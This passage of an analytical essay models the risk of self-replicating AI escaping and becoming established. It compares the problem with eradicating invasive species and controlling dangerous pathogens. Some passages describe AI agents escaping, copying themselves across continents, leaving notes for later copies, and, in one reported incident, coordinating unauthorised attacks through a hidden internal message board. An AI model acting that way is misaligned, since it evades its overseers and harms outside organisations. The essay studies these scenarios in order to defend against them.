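A serious objection is that much historical progress came from people who acted against the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have made the past better. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They reply that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects their advice because of the historical record. Whether or not the objection holds for dissent in general, it seems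 weak for self-copying agents. The harm from a bad leak is usually limited, while an established lineage keeps causing harm after everyone agrees that releasing it was a mistake.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the average values of E, p and f understates the risk if the factors get worse at the same time. Suppose that 19 years in 20 match the example above. In the remaining year, perhaps because of a war or a flaw in software that nearly everyone uses, there are 20 escapes, a 20% chance of establishment and a 50% chance that eradication fails. Multiplying the averages gives an h of 2%. The true average is about 5%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the bad years.

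Better AI models would be a common cause of this kind. A more capable agent is more likely to escape, spreads faster once out, and is harder to remove. If a new generation doubled all three factors, h would rise eightfold, from 1% to 8%. Defenders can use the better models too, but this creates a shared weakness if the agents watching for escapes run on the same model as the agents they watch.

Agents can also share the weaknesses they find, so that one agent's discovery helps the others. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident in which agents at OpenAI set up a message board inside the company's systems, exchanged what they had learned about security flaws and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside organisations. Ten barriers that would each stop a lone agent may not stop a group if any agent that gets past one tells the others how. A few safeguards that differ in kind and have different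 owners may therefore be worth more than a larger number of similar ones.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose thirty years pass without a failure. If h, the annual chance of failure, were 10%, a run that long would have a 4% chance of happening (0.9^30). By the usual statistical convention, people can rule out only values of h that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so thirty years without a failure rule out only values above 9.5%. After n years without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Ruling out values above 1% therefore takes about 300 years without a failure, and ruling out values above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

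Even that depends on steady conditions and reliable detection. Years in which agents could barely copy themselves are weak evidence about years in which they can do it easily, and a year may look quiet because nobody noticed the agents copying themselves.

Smaller events provide more evidence. With the example's values, there would be roughly 150 escapes and three established lineages in thirty years. That is enough to estimate the escape rate well, but not the chance that eradication fails. Even if defenders had removed all three lineages, the chance of failure could still be as high as 63% by the same convention. People would therefore know least about eradication, the last line of defence. Exercises on isolated networks could supply some of the missing evidence.

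Not knowing h also changes the long-run odds. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the constant-rate formula is misleading because nobody can be sure that there is a fixed yearly rate, or what it is. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Using the average rate gives an 8% chance of lasting 500 years. Averaging the chances of survival under each rate gives 48%, because a world with the low rate would very probably last. The second calculation is correct, but it reflects an even chance of being in a fairly safe world or in one that will almost certainly fail. Thirty years without a failure would only raise the chance of being in the safe one from 50% to 57%.

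### Can the yearly chance keep falling?

If h changes over time, the chance of never failing is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, where h₁ is the chance of failure in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. As long as no single year makes failure certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. When the yearly chances are small, the product is close to e raised to minus that sum.

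Suppose h, the annual risk of failure, is 1% for ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, and halves again every decade. The decades contribute 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%, half of it from the first decade. The chance of never failing, however long the world lasts, is then about e^(−0.2), or 82%.

A falling chance of failure isn't always enough to prevent failure forever. If h were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum would be infinite and failure would eventually be certain. But this world would still have an 87% chance of lasting a million years without failure. For practical purposes, the sum over the period people care about matters more than whether the sum over all time is finite. *what is existential security* makes the similar point that a constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny and the future has an end.

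That post quotes from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should treat risk as a budget to spread over its whole future. In his example, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects is 1% in one century, 0.9% in the next, 0.81% in the one after, and so on. The chance of never having such a catastrophe is then about 90%. Ord gives two reasons why keeping the risk falling might not take ever more effort. Some work, such as building good institutions, lowers the risk in many later periods, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out.

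In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that growing wiser would let humanity cut risk by several orders of magnitude, and finds too little detail on how it would do so. Greater international unity, for example, would help countries take account of harm beyond their borders. But a country with 5% of the world's people that started acting for everyone would be acting for only twenty times as many people, and Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase in concern would fall far short of what is needed.

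Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Risk might then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objects that an early model of this kind treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from technology. New safety technology can be dangerous too. The model also assumed that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

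*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a revised model in which technology itself raises the danger and a planner can give up consumption to reduce it. If the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner's best policy keeps total risk finite. This answers the complaint about technology, but the result still depends on someone choosing good policy for everyone. That assumption is doubtful for AI replication, where the least careful actor can cause the escape.

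Their work also implies that stopping AI progress would not by itself solve the problem if technology stands still at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, because the risks would add up without limit. A permanent halt would leave today's open-weight models in circulation and people able to run them. It might keep h much lower than otherwise, but it would not make the sum finite without further work. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

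Ord's point about lasting improvements is the most promising of these arguments for AI replication. A security fix built into a billion devices protects them every year with little further work. But open-weight models accumulate, and cheap hardware can run better ones over time. A large fall in h is plausible if the fixes outpace these trends for a while, but nobody has described a mechanism that would keep them ahead indefinitely.

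### When a failure can be repaired

If h can't keep falling, the world could still do well by making failures repairable. Suppose a lineage becomes established once a century on average and people need five years to remove it. The world is then free of runaway replication about 95% of the time (100 years out of every 105), and this can continue as long as people can still remove lineages. If they could never remove one, the chance of still being free after a century would be 37% and would keep falling.

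In the three-factor formula, repair means keeping f low, which protects against mistakes everywhere else, but those mistakes still have consequences. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even when people can undo an action, they waste resources undoing it and may suffer harm before they notice the problem. If defenders take five years to remove a lineage, they are exposed to it for all that time.

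A lineage that can be removed at first can become impossible to remove while people decide what to do about it. Defenders could probably remove a few hundred copies on rented servers by asking a handful of companies to shut them down. If the same lineage has spread to home devices in a hundred countries, some at war with one another, defenders may no longer be able to remove it.

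## What does the fight against invasive species show?

For more than a century, people have tried to keep rats, goats, rabbits and parasitic flies out of places where they do harm, or to remove them once they arrive. Hundreds of islands have been cleared of invasive animals, and one Canadian province has kept rats out for over seventy years. A defence at the southern end of Central America held back a flesh-eating fly for nearly two decades, then collapsed. No defence against AI replication has a comparable history, so these cases are some of the best evidence on how permanent prevention works and breaks down.

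### Why late removal costs more

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. The first is arrival, when a few individuals reach new territory. Many such groups die out, but if enough individuals survive and breed to sustain the population, the species is established. It then spreads into the surrounding area. An AI escape corresponds to the arrival stage.

Rats in western Canada show how removal becomes harder and more expensive as an invasive species settles and spreads. A single new arrival is easy to remove. The Wildlife Society's *Why are there no rats in Alberta* describes a rat that rode into the province inside a car and was killed by mechanics who found it while changing the filters. Rats that had settled in Calgary's recycling plants were much harder to remove, because the buildings were large, full of hiding places and constantly restocked with food. In neighbouring Saskatchewan,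 where rats have spread widely, the province spends about C$1.2 million a year on control, yet rats still cause over C$15 million a year in agricultural damage, according to Works in Progress' *How Alberta eradicated rats* (2026).

Removal also gets harder towards the end. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020), written in the 1990s, describes a twelve-year campaign against wild goats on Raoul Island in New Zealand. The goats that survived each cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. With fewer goats grazing, the plants grew back, the survivors ate better and their birth rate doubled. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep numbers falling. The last five goats cost $10,000 each to remove, and finding the last one took 1,000 days of hunting on an island of about 29 square kilometres.

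How far a species travels seems to matter more for eradication than how fast it breeds. Britain got rid of muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that breed quickly but don't move far. It failed with mink, which breed much more slowly but disperse widely. Bomford and O'Brien take this comparison from the ecologist Michael Usher. It is a bad sign for eradicating self-replicating AI, because in Palisade's experiment a chain of three copies crossed three continents in under three hours.

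### When eradication is possible

In 1995, Bomford and O'Brien first published six conditions for eradicating a pest. The first three are essential, and the others determine whether eradication is better than permanent control. The table gives their verdicts on three Australian cases.

| Condition | Goats, whole mainland | Rabbits, whole mainland | Foxes, one nature reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
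| Removal outpaces breeding at every density | probably not | probably not | yes |
| No animals enter from outside | no | yes | uncertain |
| Every breeding animal can be reached | probably | probably not | yes |
| Survivors can be detected when rare | probably not | probably not | uncertain |
| Benefits justify the cost | probably not | no | probably |
| Society and politics allow it | uncertain | probably | yes |

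The first condition is strict because it applies even when few animals are left. Wild goat populations under culling can grow by 75% a year, so hunters have to kill about 43% of them each year just to keep numbers level (1 − 1/1.75, the same formula as for vaccination). To eradicate the goats, they have to exceed that rate even when goats are so scarce that a hunter might search for weeks without seeing one. Similarly, an AI lineage's reproduction number has to stay below 1 when ten copies are left as well as when there are 10,000.

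The second condition explains why some eradications don't last. Of 27 insect eradication programmes in California that were counted as successful, 15 were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly. People can also bring a pest back on purpose. Recreational hunters in Australia are believed to have released goats so they could hunt them.

No single method is likely to meet the third condition, because some animals avoid traps and others resist poison. Conservation workers cleared possums from Kapiti Island in New Zealand by combining traps, poison and trained dogs. Finding the survivors may require a separate method. For example, hunters release a goat with a radio collar, and because goats seek company, it leads them to the last hidden herd. This doesn't work with pigs, which are less sociable.

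The last two conditions are economic and political. Eradication costs a great deal at the start, and conventional economics gives little weight to benefits that come much later. Bomford and O'Brien give an example in which eradication pays for itself over thirty years if future benefits count in full, but not if they are discounted by 10% a year. Political opposition can also stop a technically sound campaign. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

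Bomford and O'Brien found that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many attempts. They cite the ecologist John Parkes's warning that an eradication campaign that kills 99% of the animals has still failed.

### Islands are the easy case

Eradication has a much better record on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiles every reported attempt to remove invasive vertebrates from islands before 2020. There were 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, more than half of them against rats, and 88% succeeded.

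That figure leaves out 167 attempts after which the animals came back. If these count as failures, the success rate drops to about 78%. Rats reinvaded after about one in five of the operations that had cleared them from an island. Spatz and colleagues note that people under-report failures, so the true success rates may be lower still.

The sea makes eradication easier on an island, because it keeps new animals out and stops the survivors from leaving. Most of the islands were also small and had no human residents. The median island that conservationists cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares, which was small enough for crews to poison all of it at once. On inhabited islands, the success rate was 82%.

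A company network with no outside connection is the closest equivalent to an island for an AI lineage. Defenders who found a lineage there could shut down every machine and rebuild each one from scratch. The internet is more like a continent, where nobody can rule out re-entry, so it is better compared to places where the pest is always nearby.

### Alberta's rats

Norway rats reached Alberta's eastern border in 1950, after crossing Saskatchewan at about 24 kilometres a year. A 1942 law already required every person and municipality in the province to destroy designated pests. If a landowner didn't comply, the government could do the work and bill the landowner. According to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*, officials declared rats a pest in 1950 and required every municipality to appoint a pest inspector.

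Alberta concentrated its rat control on a strip along the Saskatchewan border, 600 kilometres long and 29 wide. Rats had no other easy way in, because the mountains to the west and the cold to the north stopped them, and farms in Montana were too far apart. Inspectors check 2,000 to 4,000 properties in the zone each year, whether or not anyone has reported a rat. When they find rats, they poison or trap them. Zoos, universities and research institutions may keep rats, but private citizens may not, even as pets.

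The programme took most of a decade to bring infestations under control. Inspectors knew of one infestation in 1950 and 573 in 1955, and the yearly count stayed between about 400 and 640 until 1959. It then fell sharply, and it is now between one and five. In 1952 and 1953, contractors spread more than 63 tonnes of arsenic powder under and around 8,000 buildings. The powder poisoned livestock and pets, though some residents had heard that it was dangerous only to rodents.

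The authorities did enforce the law, but rarely. In 1956, they issued 17 formal notices and won three convictions, and they have not issued more than seven notices in any year since. The dispute over funding lasted longer. The border municipalities objected that they were paying to protect the whole province, so in 1954 the province agreed to cover half the cost of their inspectors. By 1975 it was paying for everything.

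Alberta now spends about C$500,000 a year on rat control, or roughly 10 cents per resident. Saskatchewan, which has rats, spends more than twice as much. Alberta's cost has grown from about C$50,000 in 1969–70 and C$350,000 in 2006–07, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rat control in Alberta*, but it has never become a serious burden.

The Government of Alberta's *Alberta's Rat Control Program* defines "rat-free" as having no resident rat population, though small infestations still occur. The same standard for AI would allow escapes but not establishment. Meeting this standard depends on finding each arrival quickly. The public sent in 875 reports in 2025, all of which had to be checked, and 47 turned out to be rats. Many people in Alberta have never seen a rat and mistake muskrats or squirrels for them.

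Alberta is an unusually favourable case. Norway rats can't survive a Canadian winter away from people's buildings, and farms near the border are often farther apart than a rat can travel. Wickerson, who runs the programme, doubts that other places could copy it. A Parliament of Australia assessment of pest control in general describes containment as expensive and rarely successful in the long term. *How Alberta went "rat free"* (O'Donovan, 2026) reports that rats increasingly get past Alberta's border zone by stowing away on vehicles, so even the zone may be losing some of its value. And by the rule of thumb for runs without a failure, seventy years of success are still consistent with an annual chance of failure as high as about 4%.

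### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow. The fly once lived across the southern United States, where it cost ranchers at least tens of millions of dollars a year.

The programme against the fly relied on females mating only once. Workers breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch. In a hypothetical region with 1 million wild males, the wild population would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. If crews release 9 million sterile males per generation, only one mating in ten is fertile at first, so the next generation has 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 times as many wild flies. If the releases continue at the same size, the number of wild males falls to 500,000, then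 to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and finally zero.

Unlike most methods of control, releasing sterile males gets more efficient as the pest becomes rare, because the ratio of sterile to wild males rises each generation and the sterile males find the last females without human help. But if the wild population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, sterile males must outnumber wild ones by more than four to one to shrink it. The same 9 million sterile flies would not stop the population from growing if there were more than 2.25 million wild males. The method would also fail if the sterile males were only a third as successful at mating as wild males. The original population of 1 million would then grow by 25% in a generation, even though the factory was producing as many flies as before.

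The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, although large outbreaks continued through the 1970s. It then worked with partner countries to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién, the jungle between Panama and Colombia. There, a joint US–Panamanian organisation called COPEG released millions of sterile flies every week to keep the fly from returning from South America. The Tico Times reports that in 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated this work had saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year.

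Panama averaged 25 cases of New World screwworm a year from 2001 to 2022. In 2023 it had more than 6,500, according to *Illegal cattle trade drives New World Screwworm emergence in wildlife*, by Keatts, Guerra and colleagues. The fly reached Costa Rica by mid-2023, Nicaragua by March 2024 and southern Mexico by November 2024. In June 2026, officials found it in a calf in Texas.

#### Why it failed

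Nobody has established what caused the breach. Several scientists interviewed by FactCheck.org for *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) mainly suspect the factory's own flies. By 2022, COPEG had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, though entomologists recommend a new one at least every eight. Over many generations in captivity, the flies may have become worse at competing for wild mates. COPEG tested whether its flies could perform basic functions, but there was no direct way to test whether they still worked in the field. Paul Kaiser, a retired geneticist who helped run two sterile-fly plants, called the breach "completely avoidable" and said a new strain was not established until 2024, which was too late.

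There was also no reserve supply of sterile flies. The Panama plant could produce 100 million a week, and until recently it was the only one. A second plant, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, closed in 2012 because governments thought they had the fly under control and no longer needed the second plant. Emergency money later raised Panama's output fivefold within a year, but the infested area grew faster. The entomologist David Taylor thinks that once the fly reached Nicaragua, there were too few sterile flies to keep it from reaching the United States.

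Keatts and colleagues blame the northward spread mostly on cattle smuggling. The fly doesn't travel far by itself, and new cases often skipped neighbouring districts, which fits transport by truck. In Salon's *We once rid the US of this nasty parasite* (2025), Anna Bagwell, who managed the USDA's screwworm programme, also pointed to illegal livestock transport and to more cattle moving into the region. Kaiser objects that smugglers had taken infested cattle into the Darién every year while the barrier held. Both accounts can be right, since smuggling probably explains the speed of the advance better than it explains the original breach. The pandemic, which disrupted sterile-fly work across Central America, may also have contributed.

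Politicians in each American party blamed the other party's president, but Joseph Annelli, a former USDA emergency official, said several administrations and Congresses had failed to prepare. "Unfortunately, we are the victim of our success," he said, explaining that people no longer knew what screwworm was.

#### The cost of getting the barrier back

By mid-November 2026, the United States had 139 animal cases of New World screwworm in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) reports that officials confirmed 53 cases in the first half of November, compared with fewer than ten in August and September together. Cases rose in all three states in November, according to *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas* (Scott, 2026). Officials had also caught flies in traps, and they count those separately,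 according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). Texas was restricting the movement of pets and livestock in all or part of 31 counties.

The USDA approved about $275 million in emergency funds against screwworm in 2023 and 2024. According to APHIS, the department's inspection service, the first $109.8 million was meant to eradicate the fly from Central America and Mexico and restore the barrier, using sterile flies, limits on moving animals and more surveillance. Screwworm funding under the Trump administration has reached $1.3 billion, some of it from programmes that began earlier. *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open* (Douglas, 2026) reports that the outbreak could cost the Texas livestock industry up to $1 billion. A new plant in Texas should add 100 million sterile flies a week, but it won't open until spring 2027, almost four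 years after Panama declared an emergency.

In an earlier outbreak, in 2016, screwworm appeared in the Florida Keys, a chain of small islands, and 15–20% of the endangered Key deer died of it or were put down. Officials treated deer, brought in sterile flies and ended the outbreak before the next fawning season. The fly and the main control method were the same as in Central America, but the area was small and the Panama plant had enough sterile flies to spare.

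### What carries over to AI

Alberta's most useful precedent may be the law it passed eight years before the first rat arrived, which meant that inspectors could enter farms and order people to act as soon as rats appeared. If governments waited for an AI escape before deciding who may order a cloud company to shut down servers, or who pays if the order was a mistake, the lineage could spread while they argued. Alberta's 875 reports also suggest that most alarms will be false. A response team would need enough staff to check them all, and companies would need to keep reporting even after twenty false alarms in a row.

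Preventing runaway AI replication would raise the dispute over who should pay for Alberta's inspectors on a larger scale. A small country or hosting company that watches its servers carefully protects everyone else, but it has little reason to spend as much as the rest of the world would like. Alberta solved this problem because its provincial government could take over the bill, but there is no world government to do the same.

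Before the screwworm barrier failed, its managers could count the flies they released, but they couldn't measure how well those flies worked against the current wild population. AI defenders could make the same mistake if they counted how many servers ran detection software and tested it only against old agents. They would need regular trials against the newest models, preferably by people who didn't build the defence. They would also need to keep a second, different defence in working order. It would look like waste in every year that the first one worked, and governments cut that sort of spending in Chiapas.

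Alberta could control Norway rats partly because the rats depend on buildings that people own and can inspect. AI copies depend on people even more, because they need electricity, hardware and usually a network connection, and every machine they run on has an owner. Defenders can also send a security fix to millions of machines without first finding the copies, which gives the fix some of the advantage that sterile flies have in eliminating the last wild flies.

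### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference between biological invasions and runaway AI replication is speed. Alberta had nearly ten years to learn how to control rats, and the screwworm took about three years to spread from the outbreak in Panama to Texas. An AI lineage that doubled every three days would have time to double 60 times in the six months between a spring and an autumn inspection, and it would run out of suitable machines long before the second inspection. Defenders would need to monitor continuously and have their equivalent of the sterile-fly plant running before an outbreak began.

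Runaway AI replication also has no equivalent of the Saskatchewan border. Alberta could leave most of its frontier unguarded because geography protected it, but an AI copy can enter from any connected machine and move between countries that share no border in a fraction of a second. Companies can build barriers around data centres or internal networks, but these resemble fences on a continent, which Bomford and O'Brien describe as expensive and always likely to fail eventually.

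Animals adapt too, as the goats on Raoul Island did, but within narrow limits. A screwworm can't work out why its eggs aren't hatching and look for a different mate. An AI agent can read an error message, change its method within minutes and leave notes for later copies, as the agents in Zhou and Freeman's tests did. So a defence that has worked for years against one generation of models might fail against the next, even if the defence hasn't deteriorated.

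An eradicated rat population can return only if live rats arrive from somewhere else, whereas an AI lineage can restart from a single stored file. While stored, the file does not age, need food or show any activity, and years later it can produce a copy identical to the ones that defenders removed. Alberta can order the owner of a pet rat to send it out of the province, but no authority could find and delete every private download of an open-weight model.

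## What do controls on dangerous pathogens show?

A stored virus can start an outbreak decades later, much as a stored model file could restart an AI lineage. Scientists can also rebuild some viruses from a published genetic sequence, so destroying every sample doesn't guarantee that a disease can't return. Governments have struggled with these problems for more than forty years, trying to lock up the remaining smallpox virus, limit experiments that make other pathogens more dangerous, and, most recently, stop scientists from creating a kind of organism that does not exist yet.

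### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated. No other human disease has been eradicated.

Several traits made smallpox easier to eradicate. The virus infected only people, so it couldn't persist in wild animals. Almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and they rarely passed it on before they felt ill. One dose of a cheap vaccine that withstood tropical heat gave years of protection, and it often worked even a few days after exposure. In a population without immunity, each case infected an estimated 3.5 to 6 other people on average. By the formula 1 − 1/R, where R is that average, vaccinators had to block about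 71–83% of transmission. They did this largely by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it, with about two weeks to act before the next set of cases appeared.

Defenders against an AI lineage would have one of these advantages, because a security fix protects a machine much as a vaccine protects a person. But a machine running a hidden copy may show no visible sign comparable to a rash. Copies could also run on many kinds of hardware and might produce new copies within an hour.

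In August 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease. She died that September. She had worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry thought the virus had travelled through a duct, but a court acquitted the university, and nobody has established how it reached her. WHO had already turned down the laboratory's application to become one of its official smallpox centres, partly over safety, and the laboratory was due to close within months.

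Dozens of laboratories then destroyed their smallpox samples or gave them up. By 1984, only two still officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO's member states planned to destroy those stocks too but have repeatedly put it off, because some scientists want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines.

The official list turned out to be incomplete. In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Tests found live virus in two of them. For thirty years, the United States had reported in good faith that all its smallpox was in Atlanta. An inventory of model files would be much less reliable, since anyone can copy a file without removing the original.

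In 2017, news emerged that virologists at the University of Alberta had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, from DNA they had ordered from a company. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. Horsepox does not endanger people, but the genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, and the experiment left little doubt that a skilled team could recreate that virus too. WHO forbids all but two official laboratories to hold more than 20% of the smallpox genome, but it has no way to search for violations. Deleting an AI model likewise does not prevent its replacement, because the people who know how to train such a model can train another, and the cost of doing so tends to fall.

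Still, there has been no smallpox outbreak in the 48 years since the one in Birmingham. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with an annual chance of an outbreak of up to about 6%, though the true figure is probably much lower because so few people have access to the virus.

### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

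A US advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details of the bird flu experiments, then changed its mind in 2012, and the journals published both papers. Bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped work for about a year. They resumed in January 2013, and the US government announced new rules the next month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The viruses already existed by the time anyone outside the laboratories debated the risk, and the only question left was what to publish.

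The United States has changed its controls repeatedly since then.

| Control | What it covered | Who decided | What escaped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 dual-use policy | seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | federal funding agencies | unlisted agents; work without federal money |
| 2014–2017 pause | new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | the White House | other pathogens; private funding |
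| 2017 framework | projects likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | the health department, if a funding agency referred the project | projects nobody referred; private funding |
| 2024 policy | a wider range of agents and experiments | institutions and agencies, with extra review for the riskiest work | private funding, except through institutions that also took federal money |
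| May 2025 executive order | federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research, suspended until new rules | the president, then each agency | private funding; work in doubt because of vague wording |
| July 2026 policy | seven outcomes in research on any biological agent | funding agencies, advised by one national review body | most private and purely computational work; foreign work without US money |

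The 2014 pause followed a summer of safety failures at American laboratories, including the smallpox vials and accidents with anthrax and bird flu at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later reforms took longer. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the advisory board began discussing broader rules in January 2020 but put them on hold so its members could focus on the pandemic. The resulting 2024 policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had disliked, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). President Trump's order came one day before that policy was due to take effect and called for a replacement within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

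The rules have never fully covered privately funded research. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for an experiment with a hybrid coronavirus, its officials said the study had no federal funding and so fell outside the rules, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* recounts. The 2024 policy was meant to narrow this gap without new legislation. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) explain that institutions with any federal life-science money were to apply similar oversight to their other projects. The policy did not bind companies that took no federal money.

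The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on July 20, bars federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. Unlike earlier policy, it does not rely on a list of pathogens. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify their conclusions. Anyone who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours, and a researcher or institution that fails to do so can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. The national review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is harmless, so a false declaration would have at least a 75% chance of escaping an audit each year.

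The wording has drawn complaints from both sides. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiologists' society that fears the rules will hinder responses to future outbreaks. That fear has some basis. About half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Those projects remain on hold until agencies issue guidance and the review body is in place. The policy set autumn 2026 deadlines for both and gave institutions until January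 2027 to form their own review boards.

AI rules would face the same choice between a list and a broad definition. A list of named models would be out of date within months. A ban on every model that can copy itself would cover Qwen3.6-27B, the small open-weight model in Palisade's experiment. People can already download that model and use it for ordinary programming.

### How often do laboratories have accidents?

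The case for strict rules depends partly on how often pathogens escape, and published estimates vary widely. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated from the record of American high-containment laboratories that each laboratory had a 0.2% chance per year of a worker catching a dangerous pathogen. They combined this with estimates that a transmissible flu strain would have a 5–60% chance of spreading widely from one infected worker. This gave a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked with such a strain. If ten laboratories did so for ten years, the total chance would be between 1% and 10%.

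Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu experiments, objected that the average American laboratory was the wrong comparison. The infections in that record came from other microbes, and Fouchier's laboratory had extra precautions, such as sealed cages and vaccinated staff. Fouchier calculated that an accident there would lead to onward spread less than once in 33 billion years, a rate over a million times lower than the other estimate.

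Fouchier had a fair point about the precautions, but his figure of 33 billion years isn't believable. It comes from multiplying the failure rates of many safeguards as if they were independent, but one careless manager or an unnoticed design fault can defeat several at once. The Birmingham laboratory was also supposed to be safe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more plausible, though it rests on only a few infections.

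Better data would help, but laboratories have had little obligation to collect it. A review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 laboratory infections and 16 escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, and nobody knows how many more went unreported. The accident-reporting rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft that would extend the rules to biohazards in general and require a report of any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, including possible exposures.

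In 1977, a probable accident released an influenza strain in China or the Soviet Union that was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer since then, and it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world, and its descendants circulated until 2009. The strain was fairly mild, but nobody could recall it once it had spread, and the same would have been true of a deadlier one.

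### An organism that doesn't exist yet

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. DNA is built from right-handed parts, and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all these molecules would have to change together. But scientists might one day build one.

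In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no mirror-image form, which are common in soil and inside animals. It might then spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

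The group didn't think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but it might evolve around the restriction, and another laboratory could remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. The chance of eradicating an established lineage is close to zero, so keeping the world free of mirror bacteria depends entirely on prevention.

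The warning about mirror cells carried weight because several of its authors had wanted to build them. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, one University of Minnesota researcher describes joining such a project with no training in ecology or medicine. No procedure would have brought in someone who had that training. The researcher learned of the danger only through separate work on biosafety, and calls that luck.

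#### Where to stop

Adamala and colleagues propose limits that apply several steps before a mirror bacterium exists. They would forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They would not restrict most work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body doesn't break them down easily, or most research on building ordinary cells from scratch.

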